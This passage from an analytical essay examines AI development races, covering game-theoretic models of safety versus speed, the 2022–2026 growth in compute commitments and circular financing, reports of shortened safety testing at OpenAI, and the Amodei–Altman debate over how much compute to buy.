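Now suppose every team knows every other team's capability. Two teams have capabilities of 1.2 and 0.8, and e is still 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.7, its rival could win by choosing slightly less than 0.3. That would give the rival nearly a 30% chance of success, which is better than letting the leader win. The leader therefore chooses 0.4, because the rival would then have to drop all precautions to catch up and would gain nothing. In general, the leader's safety level equals the capability gap divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

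The leader wins, as it would have if both teams had been completely safe, but now there is a 60% chance of disaster. If the gap were half as large, the chance would be 80%.

In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability. Weaker teams take more risk, and a team with capability c chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), again up to 1. Averaging over all the possible capabilities, with μ = 1.5, gives these chances of disaster:

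| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

More teams make a disaster more likely in these cases, except when teams know only their own capability and differ widely in it. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because the winner of a larger field is more likely to be a strong team that takes few risks.

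Lower enmity (e) always reduces the risk. Armstrong and colleagues had hostility in mind, but e measures how much a team loses when another team wins. A developer that would go bankrupt if a rival won has something like a high e, even if it bears the rival no ill will. On this reading, large compute commitments could make a race more dangerous by making it worse to come second, and a cash reserve could make it safer.

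Armstrong and colleagues' most surprising result is that teams are safest when they know least about capabilities, but it may not be robust. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) summarises a later model in which revealing capabilities publicly usually reduces risk. The exception is a highly competitive race in which cutting corners almost guarantees victory, which is close to what Armstrong and colleagues assume.

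The percentages shouldn't be read as forecasts, because they depend on assuming a single winner, a single decision about safety and an exact trade of safety for speed. The danger of a close race carries over better to real AI development. If compute adds to capability, a leader that buys less of it lets its rival come closer and may then cut safety to stay ahead, while a follower that buys less gives the leader room to be careful. The patent-race models also suggested that competitors move faster when a race is close.

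### When careless developers prosper

Han and colleagues modelled a race with many rounds in *To Regulate or Not* (2020), in which teams tend to copy whichever approach has done best. Teams that pay for precautions advance more slowly than careless teams, which risk a setback or getting caught.

Careless play spreads when a team could win soon, because the final prize is then much larger than anything it earns along the way. Regulation would help only in some of these cases. If the risk is very high, teams avoid it on their own, and if it is very low, society may gain more from fast progress than it loses. The dilemma arises at intermediate levels of risk, where each team gains by playing carelessly but all of them end up worse off. In longer races, Han and colleagues also found conditions in which society would benefit if teams took more risk.

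*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) discussed three outside incentives for a company to invest in safety: customers may prefer safer products, courts may make the company pay for harm, and regulators may penalise it. Market forces encourage safety less when customers can't judge how safe a product is or when the harm falls on other people. Each company might then be willing to invest in safety only if its rivals did too.

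Askell and colleagues argued that companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust one another, share the gains from cooperating, and would all suffer if none cooperated. It also helps if a company loses little when a rival breaks its word, and the rival gains little by breaking it. Finances affect at least how much a company can afford to lose. A developer with plenty of cash can survive a few months of losing customers to a rival that cheats, but one with large payments due may not be able to risk it.

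### Buying speed and buying safety

Jensen and colleagues brought spending into a model of AI safety. Each developer buys compute at a given price and divides it between performance and safety:

performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

safety = A × (compute for safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive a developer is at each task, and α and β measure how quickly the results grow as it adds compute. The key quantity, θ, measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. If customers will buy only safe systems, as with self-driving cars, θ may be low or even negative.

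Safety here means the odds against a disaster, so a developer with a safety level of 9 has a 90% chance of avoiding one. In the main version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster, so two developers at that level have an 81% chance of both avoiding one. In another version, only the winner can cause a disaster. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. The winner gets 1 if there is no disaster, each developer loses d if there is one, and each pays for the compute it has used.

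Jensen and colleagues used a computer to find the outcomes, letting each developer adjust its plans until none wanted to change. They then tested their general claims on many combinations of values, so the claims are patterns in the model that have not been proved mathematically.

When the developers are identical, more expensive compute makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold is 1, and a developer with a 90% chance of avoiding disaster quadruples its compute for both tasks. If θ is 2, its odds of avoiding disaster fall from 9 to 4.5, and the chance falls to 82%. If θ is 0.5, the odds rise to about 12.7 and the chance to 93%. Developers would also change how they divide the compute, but the threshold stays the same. A general shortage of chips would therefore make AI safer only if the difficulty of safety rises fast enough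 as systems improve.

Cloud companies can also offer one developer a lower price than another. A large enough discount makes the outcome almost perfectly safe, because the favoured developer no longer has to worry about its rivals and can use its cheap compute for safety. A smaller discount can make the outcome less safe. The result for large discounts also assumes that developers care about performance only as a way to win. A developer that wanted a more capable system for its own sake might keep improving performance instead.

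Jensen and colleagues found that giving a modest subsidy to the more cautious developer can backfire. Which developer should receive it depends partly on what makes a developer cautious.

A developer may be cautious because it believes that safety takes a lot of work. If its rival thinks safety is far easier, and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, subsidising the cautious developer is safer, because a rival that thinks safety is trivial would spend very little on it. But if the two disagree only somewhat, subsidising the less cautious one may do more good. When either developer can cause a disaster, subsidising the cautious one is not necessarily the better choice, even if they disagree widely.

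Another kind of cautious developer expects to lose more from a disaster. In this case, subsidising its rival is often better, because a careless developer that falls behind will cut safety sharply to catch up, and the cautious one may not be able to make up for that. If the cautious developer falls behind instead, it sacrifices less safety, and the careless one feels less pressure because it is ahead. In one example, the cautious developer expected to lose twice as much from a disaster as its rival did, and helping the rival was safer at every value of θ shown. With safety research ten times as productive and performance research half as productive, helping the cautious developer became safer when θ was high.

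Jensen and colleagues also modelled a race in which one developer was twice as productive as its rival at improving performance, and a subsidy could halve the price of compute. When θ was fairly high, subsidising the more productive developer was safest because it relieved the pressure on the likely winner. When θ was very high, offering no subsidy was safest. When θ was low, subsidising the weaker developer could be better, because a developer that falls too far behind cuts corners on safety.

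These results cast doubt on the idea that a responsible developer makes AI safer by acquiring more compute. Epoch AI estimates that the largest developers had fairly similar computing capacity at the end of 2025, so none had the overwhelming advantage that makes a subsidy reliably safe in the model. The results also don't show that a cautious developer should buy less compute. Doing so might ease the pressure on a careless rival, but it would make that rival more likely to win, which matters most if the danger comes from the winner. A developer's spending discipline doesn't necessarily mean it is careful about disasters.

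### Where the money runs out

Most of these models include a cost of competing. Very few include the possibility that a competitor can't pay it.

| Model | What competitors give up | Limit on spending |
|---|---|---|
| Loury; Dasgupta and Stiglitz | Money for research | None |
| Fudenberg and colleagues | Money in each period of research | None, but firms may quit |
| Harris and Vickers (1985) | Effort at each move | None |
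| O'Neill; Leininger | Bids or research investments | Fixed budgets |
| Dekel and colleagues | Bids | Fixed budgets in one version, none in another |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Safety | No money in the model |
| Jensen and colleagues | Money for compute | None, and developers can't enter or leave |

Costs and budgets limit spending in different ways. In Jensen and colleagues' model, a developer buys less compute when the price rises because the extra chips are no longer worth it. It never faces a bill it can't pay or has to release a model to raise cash. In the auctions with budgets, a bidder stops when it reaches its limit. It owes nothing to a lender, and nobody else loses money when it fails.

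None of these models includes debt or bankruptcy, so the limited liability effect can't arise in them. They also leave out investors who decide whether to provide more money after seeing a developer's latest results. Competitors in these models hurry because of their rivals, not because a payment is due, so the models are more useful for judging how rivals react to restraint than whether financial pressure leads to faster releases.

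## 2022 to autumn 2025: commitments outgrow revenue

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Google rewrote its plans within weeks. Over the next three years, AI developers increasingly competed on how much compute they promised to buy. By November 2025, OpenAI's announced commitments were more than a hundred times its revenue for that year.

### Google's "code red"

Google already had a chatbot, LaMDA, which it had offered to a small number of people. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2025 that the product had still had a lot of problems, and that without ChatGPT Google would probably have launched a chatbot "maybe a few months down the line" (Fortune, 2025). After ChatGPT appeared, Pichai declared a "code red" in December 2022. By January 2023, Google planned to unveil more than 20 products that year, according to a New York Times report carried by Deccan Herald. It had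 also set up a fast-track review for AI products and intended to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept when releasing them.

Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation, draws on internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former employees to describe how this affected testing. Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told reviewers in December that a score of 80% or 85% on fairness might be enough for a launch, though child safety would still need 100%. In March 2023, members of Gennai's team judged that the Bard chatbot could cause harm and wasn't ready. People familiar with the matter said Gennai overruled them, and Google soon released Bard as an "experiment".

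Gennai replied that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to a group of senior leaders, who approved a limited launch with stronger safeguards. Google said responsible AI remained a top priority. Some employees thought the company had tested enough and that Bard was safer than its competitors.

The employees who complained blamed competition with OpenAI, and Google's finances suggest they were right. Its parent company made a profit of about $60 billion in 2022, so Google didn't need revenue from Bard to cover its costs. It competed because it feared losing part of a search business that brought in $149 billion a year, and spending discipline would have done little to prevent that kind of rivalry.

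### From Microsoft's billions to Stargate

Microsoft had been investing in OpenAI since 2019, and in January 2023 it agreed to invest a reported $10 billion more. Tech Newsday's *Google issues Code Red over Microsoft investment in OpenAI* (2023) attributed Google's code red to this deal, but Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had declared it a month earlier. Microsoft supplied data centres as well as money, and for years OpenAI rented its computing capacity only from Microsoft.

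By 2025, OpenAI wanted more than one supplier. On 21 January, it announced Stargate at the White House with the Japanese investment group SoftBank and the software company Oracle. The partners said the joint venture would spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. Elon Musk, who owns a rival developer, said the partners didn't have the money, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, denied. In September, the partners named five more sites and said their planned capacity was now nearly seven gigawatts, more than three times what OpenAI had at the end of that year.

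If Stargate was meant to discourage competitors, it failed. Three days after the announcement, Meta said its capital expenditures would be $60 billion to $65 billion in 2025, up from $39 billion in 2024. By Spence's argument, only firm commitments deter rivals, and most of Stargate was still a plan.

The largest deals came in the autumn. The Decoder's *OpenAI has now signed $1 trillion worth of AI infrastructure contracts* put the total in October at about $1 trillion for more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank DA Davidson, said that OpenAI was "in no position to make any of these commitments". In a post on 6 November quoted by CIOL (2025), Altman put the total at about $1.4 trillion over eight years and called a shortage of compute a bigger risk than a surplus.

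The investor Tunguz counted $1.15 trillion of this by supplier. Broadcom accounted for $350 billion, Oracle for $300 billion and Microsoft for $250 billion, with Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and CoreWeave sharing the remaining $250 billion. Tunguz also estimated when the payments would fall due, which OpenAI had not disclosed:

| Year | Estimated payments | OpenAI's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $6 billion | $13 billion (actual) |
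| 2026 | $14 billion | |
| 2027 | $50 billion | |
| 2028 | $112 billion | about $100 billion (forecast) |
| 2029 | $173 billion | |
| 2030 | $295 billion | about $200 billion (forecast) |

The forecasts come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in the summer of 2025, which Smith (2025) reported in *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028*. The documents forecast a 2028 operating loss of $74 billion, roughly three-quarters of that year's revenue, and the 2028 revenue figure is inferred from this. OpenAI made these forecasts before signing its latest deals, so it may have later expected to earn more. On these numbers, however, OpenAI could easily afford its commitments for two years, after which they grew larger than its total expected revenue.

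Such a schedule puts little immediate pressure on a company's cash, but OpenAI had to keep convincing investors that its revenue would grow roughly fifteenfold in five years. A disappointing model could weaken their confidence long before the largest payments were due.

The $1.4 trillion was also less firm than "commitment" implies. It mixed contracts with letters of intent, and some of the deals had no published price. OpenAI later told investors to expect about $600 billion of infrastructure spending through 2030, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. That is less than half the earlier figure, but much of the difference may come from counting fewer years, since Tunguz's estimates for the same years add up to $650 billion.

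### What OpenAI earned and lost in 2025

OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 leaked in June 2026. The journalist Zitron published detailed figures in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, and people familiar with the matter confirmed the main ones to the Financial Times.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.70 billion | $13.07 billion |
| Cost of serving customers | $2.65 billion | $7.50 billion |
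| Research and development | $7.81 billion | $19.18 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $1.11 billion | $5.73 billion |
| Administration | $0.91 billion | $1.57 billion |
| Operating loss | $8.78 billion | $20.92 billion |

OpenAI's operating loss more than doubled, but revenue grew faster, so the loss fell from 2.4 to 1.6 times revenue. However, the spending OpenAI had promised for later years outgrew revenue.

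Newspapers reported several other figures for the same year's loss. The net loss attributable to OpenAI was $38.5 billion, mostly because rights it had given investors rose in value, which cost it no cash. The Financial Times' *OpenAI spending hit $34bn last year ahead of planned IPO* also gives a loss of $8 billion, citing a person familiar with the accounts. The $8 billion figure excludes all non-cash expenses, including shares given to staff and computing credits from Microsoft. OpenAI declined to comment.

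The $8 billion figure is the best guide to how soon OpenAI would need new money, but $20.92 billion is a better measure of what its work cost. OpenAI ended the year with roughly $25 billion in cash, enough to cover about three years of losses at $8 billion a year if its spending didn't grow.

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in November 2025 that the company had healthy margins and could break even if it wanted to. Judging by its accounts, that would probably have required large cuts. Even with no research and development, OpenAI would have had an operating loss of about $1.7 billion, although it could also have spent less on marketing, and some of its expenses required no cash. Without research, its models would soon have become outdated, so it probably could not have kept breaking even this way.

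Anthropic's plans at the time were more cautious than OpenAI's. Smith reports that Anthropic expected to burn cash equal to about a third of its revenue in 2026 and 9% in 2027, while OpenAI expected 57% in both years. OpenAI's forecast cash burn before making a profit was about 14 times Anthropic's.

### How a supplier pays its own customer

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer, which then spends the money on the supplier's products. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI worked partly like this. According to Zitron's figures, OpenAI incurred $17.2 billion of expenses with Microsoft in 2025, about half its total costs. That was more than the roughly $13 billion Microsoft had committed to invest since 2019. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that OpenAI, in turn, got about 9% of its revenue from two of its investors, Microsoft and SoftBank.

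Nvidia's proposed investment in OpenAI shows the steps more clearly. The two companies signed a letter of intent on 22 September 2025, which OpenAI (2025) announced as a plan to deploy ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems. For each gigawatt, it would have worked roughly like this:

1. OpenAI arranges a data centre. Its executives put the full cost of a gigawatt at about $50 billion.
2. As the equipment goes into service, Nvidia buys $10 billion of OpenAI's shares. Tunguz reports that the first purchase would value OpenAI at $500 billion, and later ones would use its valuation at the time.
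3. OpenAI buys or leases about $35 billion of Nvidia's chips, according to an estimate by New Street Research.
4. Nvidia records the payments as revenue and keeps the shares.

After ten rounds, Nvidia would have invested $100 billion. "Most of the money will go back to Nvidia," Friar said.

Critics worried that deals like this made demand for chips look stronger than it was. This one could have had that effect, but Nvidia's $10 billion would have covered less than a third of the chips in each round and only a fifth of the whole data centre. OpenAI would still have had to get the other $40 billion from customers, lenders or other investors.

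The effect of Nvidia's support on borrowing may matter more for spending discipline. Kahn (2025) reports in *Nvidia's $100 billion OpenAI investment raises eyebrows and a key question* that start-ups building data centres sometimes paid interest of 15%, compared with 6% to 9% for a large established company. Nvidia's support brought the rates for OpenAI and the cloud company CoreWeave closer to the lower range. One analyst compared this to a parent co-signing a mortgage. The oil companies that Gilje studied took fewer risks partly because their banks monitored them. Lenders have less reason to monitor a borrower that has Nvidia's backing, and Nvidia has a reason to want its customers to spend more.

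Telecommunications equipment makers such as Nortel, Lucent and Cisco had used similar financing in the late 1990s, lending customers money to buy their products. Kahn reports that just before the crash of 2001, the financing provided by the five largest equipment makers exceeded 123% of their combined earnings. Many of the customers went bankrupt, and the equipment makers bore the losses.

Nvidia never carried out the September plan. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in February 2026 that the $100 billion was "never a commitment", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Investment Wasn’t ‘a Commitment,’ Nvidia’s Huang Says* (2026). Nvidia bought $30 billion of OpenAI's shares later that month instead. In August it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of obligations for an Ohio data centre that OpenAI would lease, according to Hong's *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion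 lower* (2026). Huang disputes that such deals are circular and says they secure long-lived sites for Nvidia's chips. But a supplier that guarantees its customer's obligations still bears part of the loss if the customer fails.

OpenAI's other partners took on similar risks by borrowing to build what it had ordered. The Irish Times' *OpenAI partners amass $100bn debt pile to fund its ambitions* (2025) reports that Oracle alone had sold $18 billion of bonds to pay for its commitments to OpenAI. OpenAI could therefore take risks with borrowed money while owing lenders comparatively little itself. This resembles Brander and Lewis's limited liability effect, except that other companies owe the debt.

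### DeepSeek and the price of catching up

On 20 January 2025, the day before the Stargate announcement, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek had reported that V3, the model it built R1 on, cost only $5.6 million to train. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, a loss of nearly $600 billion in market value, as investors wondered whether developers needed so many chips.

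DeepSeek calculated the $5.6 million by multiplying the 2.788 million chip-hours in V3's final training run by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek stated in its technical report that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments. It also excluded salaries, the purchase of the chips, and the cost of the additional training that produced R1, which DeepSeek later put at $294,000. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion.

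Comparing $5.6 million with OpenAI's research budget of several billion dollars therefore makes little sense. Amodei argued that month that DeepSeek had roughly matched American models seven to ten months older, and that Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions of dollars training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Amodei was defending a DeepSeek competitor, but a severalfold cost gap is more plausible than a thousandfold one. DeepSeek had still come close to the leaders with far fewer chips.

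DeepSeek's rivals did not cut their spending. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $52.5 billion on capital expenditure in 2024. Two weeks after DeepSeek released R1, Alphabet announced a plan to spend $75 billion in 2025, and by October it expected to spend at least $91 billion. Meta raised its plan to at least $70 billion. DeepSeek's success didn't persuade these companies that they could compete while spending less, though they might have spent even more if DeepSeek hadn't existed.

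We would expect this if developers value extra capability highly. When training becomes more efficient, a developer can build the same model for less money or a better one for the same money, and in a race it has good reason to build the better one. Cheaper models can also attract more customers, so the developer needs more chips for inference.

DeepSeek may even have sped up OpenAI's releases. Altman praised R1's performance for its price and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases" in response. OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January, but before R1 appeared Altman had already promised the model within a couple of weeks, so its release is poor evidence that OpenAI changed its plans.

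DeepSeek spent little but still made the race more intense, because its rivals were responding to its model rather than its budget. Its example doesn't show what happens when a developer deliberately holds back, since DeepSeek was developing as fast as it could with a chip supply limited partly by American export controls.

### Shorter tests at OpenAI

The first detailed accounts of hurried safety testing at OpenAI concerned GPT-4o, which the company released in May 2024. In July, The Washington Post reported that staff had felt pressure to finish new tests for catastrophic risks before a launch date that OpenAI's leaders had already chosen. They completed the tests in one week. One person said that OpenAI had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release.

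OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners" on safety but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the testing team said that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but that the timing had been "squeezed".

The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives chose the date because they wanted to launch GPT-4o before Google's annual developer conference, which began the day after the release. The article was about OpenAI's difficult transformation into an ordinary business, so commercial ambition was part of the story, but the immediate cause it described was a rival's event, not a payment that OpenAI had to make.

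In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days to evaluate new models. Testers had six months for GPT-4, and one said that testing had revealed some dangerous capabilities only after two months. For o3, which OpenAI was about to release, some testers had less than a week. The newspaper's sources blamed competition with companies such as Google, Meta and xAI.

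OpenAI said it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation could explain some of the difference, since a shorter test isn't necessarily worse. But it would not help much with dangers that people find only by working with a model for months.

An urgent need for cash is also unlikely to explain the shorter tests, because OpenAI had announced a funding round of up to $40 billion less than two weeks before the article appeared. It did need to justify the $300 billion valuation that its investors had just accepted, and falling behind Google would have made that harder, so financial pressure and rivalry can be difficult to tell apart. But the people who described the shorter tests cited competition from rivals as the reason.

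A few days later, on 15 April 2025, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out how it tests for severe dangers. A new clause made the influence of rivals explicit by allowing OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. In January 2023, when Google planned to "recalibrate" its risks, Altman had promised that OpenAI would "continually decrease the level of risk" it accepted as models became more powerful.

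OpenAI would do this only after confirming that the risks had changed, announcing the adjustment publicly, and judging that it would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The reasoning is that withholding a dangerous capability protects people much less once it is available elsewhere.

This reasoning is flawed because it uses the least careful developer as the baseline. If every company promises only to be somewhat safer than the worst one, all their safeguards can decline together. Two companies releasing equally dangerous models may also create more danger than one, because each release adds another chance for misuse or for a mistake by the developer.

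The clause does not mention money. Anthropic had a similar exception in its own safety policy by October 2024, although it planned to spend much less than OpenAI.

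## December 2025 to February 2026: the case for buying less

On 3 December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the New York Times' DealBook Summit that some AI companies were committing to more spending than they could safely afford. A month earlier, OpenAI's Sam Altman had argued that buying too little compute was a greater danger than buying too much. Each was defending his own company's plans.

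### The cone of uncertainty

Amodei called the problem the "cone of uncertainty", meaning the range of revenues a developer might be earning by the time its data centres open. Data centres take one or two years to build, so Anthropic had to decide in late 2025 how much compute it would have in 2027. Its run-rate revenue had grown about tenfold a year for three years, to between $8 billion and $10 billion. According to *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*, a Sources newsletter from the event, Amodei didn't know whether the figure for 2026 would be $20 billion or $50 billion.

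Anthropic aimed to buy an amount it could pay for even in a "10th percentile" outcome, one worse than 90% of possible outcomes. "We think we’re going to be okay in almost all worlds," Amodei said, as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO sees a looming economic risk*. Taken literally, this means Anthropic accepts up to a one-in-ten chance that revenue won't cover the bill, though it could then spend its cash or raise more.

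Amodei gave two reasons why Anthropic was safer than its rivals. One was that it sold mainly to businesses, whose spending he considered steadier than consumers'. That is doubtful because many of those businesses could cut back with little notice. The other was its profit margins, which he said determined how much room for error the company had.

### What caution costs

The following illustration shows why margins matter so much. Suppose a company's only cost is compute, it must order the compute in advance, and it must break even if revenue comes in at $20 billion. It can then buy $20 billion of compute. What it can sell depends on how much compute each dollar of revenue requires:

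| | $0.50 of compute per dollar of revenue | $0.80 of compute per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Compute it can buy | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Revenue that compute can support | $40 billion | $25 billion |
| Sales lost if demand reaches $50 billion | $10 billion | $25 billion |
| Compute needed to serve $50 billion of demand | $25 billion | $40 billion |
| Loss if it buys that much and demand is $20 billion | $5 billion | $20 billion |

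Both companies follow the same cautious policy, but the one with thin margins gives up half the market in a good year. If it buys for a good year instead, it loses four times as much as its competitor would in a bad one. If its costs were $0.40 or less per dollar of revenue, it could serve the whole $50 billion market and still break even at $20 billion in revenue, so caution would not reduce its sales.

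Amodei said in February 2026 that Anthropic had better margins than its competitors. The figures for 2025 don't clearly support this. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about 60 cents on inference for each dollar of revenue, while OpenAI's leaked accounts show that it spent 57 cents on serving customers. The two figures may cover different costs, and Amodei may have been referring to 2026, but Anthropic had no obvious margin advantage when it placed its orders.

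The illustration also leaves out research and training, which use chips that could otherwise serve customers. Amodei's own simplified example includes them. In it, a company pays $100 billion a year for compute, using half to serve customers who pay $150 billion and half for training, and makes a profit of $50 billion.

With those proportions, a company that must break even at $20 billion of revenue again buys $20 billion of compute. If demand turns out to be $50 billion, it can serve everybody, but that takes $16.7 billion of the compute and leaves $3.3 billion for all research, including safety research. A company that had predicted demand correctly would have $16.7 billion for research, five times as much. The cautious company makes a larger profit that year ($30 billion instead of $16.7 billion) but has far less compute to build its next model.

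A developer that buys too few chips can slow its research even if it still serves every customer. Amodei called the business a "hellish demand prediction problem" and argued that profits in AI come largely from underestimating demand. On this view, a profitable year is weak evidence that a company has matured, because the company may only have bought too few chips.

### The newsvendor's rule

Shops face a version of the same problem, and there is a standard rule for it, known as the newsvendor rule after a seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. An extra paper earns a profit if somebody buys it and wastes its cost if nobody does. The seller should keep adding papers until the expected gain from one more equals the expected loss, which happens when

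chance of having too much stock = profit lost on a missed sale ÷ (profit lost on a missed sale + cost of an unsold unit).

If compute costs $0.50 per dollar of revenue, the company loses 50 cents of profit for each dollar of sales it misses by buying too little, and wastes 50 cents for each dollar of expected sales that doesn't arrive. It should therefore buy enough compute to have a 50% chance of ending up with too much. If compute costs $0.80, those losses become 20 cents and 80 cents, so the company should buy less, accepting a 20% chance of having too much.

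If every level of demand between $20 billion and $50 billion is equally likely, the first company should order enough compute to serve $35 billion, and the second enough for $26 billion. Their survival limits in the first table were $40 billion and $25 billion, so the need to survive a bad year doesn't constrain the first company and barely constrains the second. A company that wanted only the highest average profit this year would order about as cautiously as Amodei recommended, or more so.

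Lost customers change this. A business that can't get enough capacity from one developer may move to another and stay there. If each dollar of missed sales costs a further dollar of later profit, the best orders rise steeply:

| Revenue the order can serve | $0.50 of compute per dollar of revenue | $0.80 of compute per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Best order, counting this year's profit only | $35 billion | $26 billion |
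| Best order, counting lost customers too | $42.5 billion | $38 billion |
| Largest order that breaks even at $20 billion | $40 billion | $25 billion |

The company with good margins can still order nearly as much as it wants, but the one with thin margins wants to order 50% more than it can safely pay for.

The rule also treats a $20 billion loss as twenty times as bad as a $1 billion loss. If the larger loss would close the company, it is much worse than that, because the owners also lose every later year's profit. The risk of ruin is therefore a reason to order less, closer to the survival limit. Cash raises that limit. If the second company had $10 billion in the bank that it was prepared to lose, it could buy $30 billion of compute and serve $37.5 billion of demand, which is almost its best order. Investors' money can thus allow a larger order, as a good margin does, as long as they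 provide it before the bad year.

Flexible contracts also help, because a company that can cancel an order wastes less if demand is lower than expected. Munster, whose firm Deepwater Asset Management holds a stake in OpenAI, told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's compute contracts depend on its growth rate. If he is right, OpenAI's orders were less reckless than their total suggests. It is unclear how much OpenAI could cancel, or what cancelling would cost.

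### Off by a year

Amodei gave his best-known example two months after the summit, in the podcast interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* of 13 February 2026. Patel asked him why Anthropic didn't buy far more compute if he expected AI to match a "country of geniuses" within a few years.

Amodei started with run-rate revenue of $10 billion at the start of 2026. If it kept growing tenfold a year, it would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027, and Anthropic could order $1 trillion of compute a year to match, or $5 trillion over five years. But if revenue reached only $800 billion, he said, "there's no hedge on earth" that could save the company from bankruptcy.

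This version overstates the danger because it assumes the company spends all its forecast revenue on compute. In Amodei's simplified example, a company expecting $1 trillion in revenue would buy about $667 billion of compute and still be comfortably profitable at $800 billion. A better argument from the interview is that revenue can fall short of forecasts by much more than a fifth. Fivefold annual growth for two years would bring revenue to $250 billion, and a one-year delay would leave it at $100 billion, both far too little to pay for $667 billion of compute.

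Nobody could have placed the trillion-dollar order, because it exceeded what the industry could supply. Amodei put the cost of a gigawatt at $10 billion to $15 billion a year, so $1 trillion would buy at least 67 gigawatts for a year, and he expected the whole industry to build 30 to 40 in 2027. The actual gap between Anthropic and OpenAI was smaller. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks"* (2026), Anthropic reportedly planned at least ten gigawatts over several years, while OpenAI had announced partnerships for more than 30. Amodei described Anthropic's purchases as "comparable to what the biggest players in the game are buying".

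Some comparisons made Anthropic look more frugal than this. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, compared Anthropic's $50 billion plan for American data centres with the capital expenditure that Amazon ($200 billion), Alphabet (up to $185 billion) and Meta (up to $135 billion) planned for 2026 alone. But Amazon and Alphabet build data centres for many customers, including Anthropic.

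Patel thought Amodei's caution contradicted his predictions. Amodei replied that he was confident about the technology but much less sure how soon customers would pay for it. An AI might discover a cure quickly, but companies would still have to test it, get it approved and manufacture it. He thought the gap between the "country of geniuses" and trillions of dollars in revenue could be one or two years, or conceivably five. A company that has committed to renting compute has to pay for it throughout that gap.

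That answer works only if the developer needs outside customers. Patel pointed out that the developer could use its geniuses for AI research instead. Amodei said the returns would diminish, since raising research from 50% to 70% of a company's compute would allow a model only about 1.4 times as large, and each extra dollar would improve it less than the last. This plausibly describes how models had improved so far, but it is less convincing for a system that can do the research itself, which is the case Patel was asking about.

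### If a rival buys more

When Amodei asked whether spending $1 trillion a year on compute would bring much more than spending $300 billion, Patel answered, "If your competitor is buying a trillion, yes there is." Amodei agreed there would be some gain but said the competitor might go bankrupt first.

The competitor's bankruptcy might not help much. The competitor could have taken customers and released better models before it failed. Afterwards, a new owner could buy its data centres cheaply and undercut everyone who paid full price.

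In the newsvendor calculation, the number of customers a developer loses by buying too little compute also depends on its rivals. A customer who is turned away may wait if every developer is short of compute, but will leave if a rival has plenty. OpenAI's large orders therefore gave Anthropic a reason to order more, whether or not Amodei thought those orders were wise. Caution also makes a bolder rival's orders less risky, because the customers a cautious developer turns away help pay for the rival's compute. This weakens the hope that restraint will spread.

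Competition can also reduce the profit margins that let a company spend cautiously. Amodei expected AI to settle into an industry of three or four companies, like cloud computing, with models different enough to keep prices above costs. If he is wrong and they compete mainly on price, each dollar of revenue will need more compute, and the cautious company will move from the left-hand column of these tables towards the right.

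### Altman's case for buying more

In a post on 6 November 2025, Altman called the risk of too little compute "more significant and more likely than the risk of having too much". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI faces questions over calls for government support* (2025), his evidence was that OpenAI was already holding back features and models for lack of capacity. A few days earlier, he had acknowledged that OpenAI could miss its revenue forecasts if it didn't get enough compute (Fortune, 2025). In a December interview quoted in Hiner's *Altman on OpenAI's IPO, jobs, AGI and GPT-6*, he said that "if we had double the compute, we'd be at double the revenue". Of the $1.4 trillion in planned spending, he said, "I wish we could do it faster."

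OpenAI spent $7.5 billion on serving customers in 2025. If doubling its compute would have doubled its revenue, another $7.5 billion would have brought in another $13 billion, and the case for buying more would be overwhelming. But extra compute for people who use ChatGPT free earns little until OpenAI sells advertising. It also isn't obvious that a shortage of chips limited ChatGPT's popularity that autumn, since visits to its website fell from October to November. Website visits don't capture demand from business customers, though, who may well have wanted more than OpenAI could supply.

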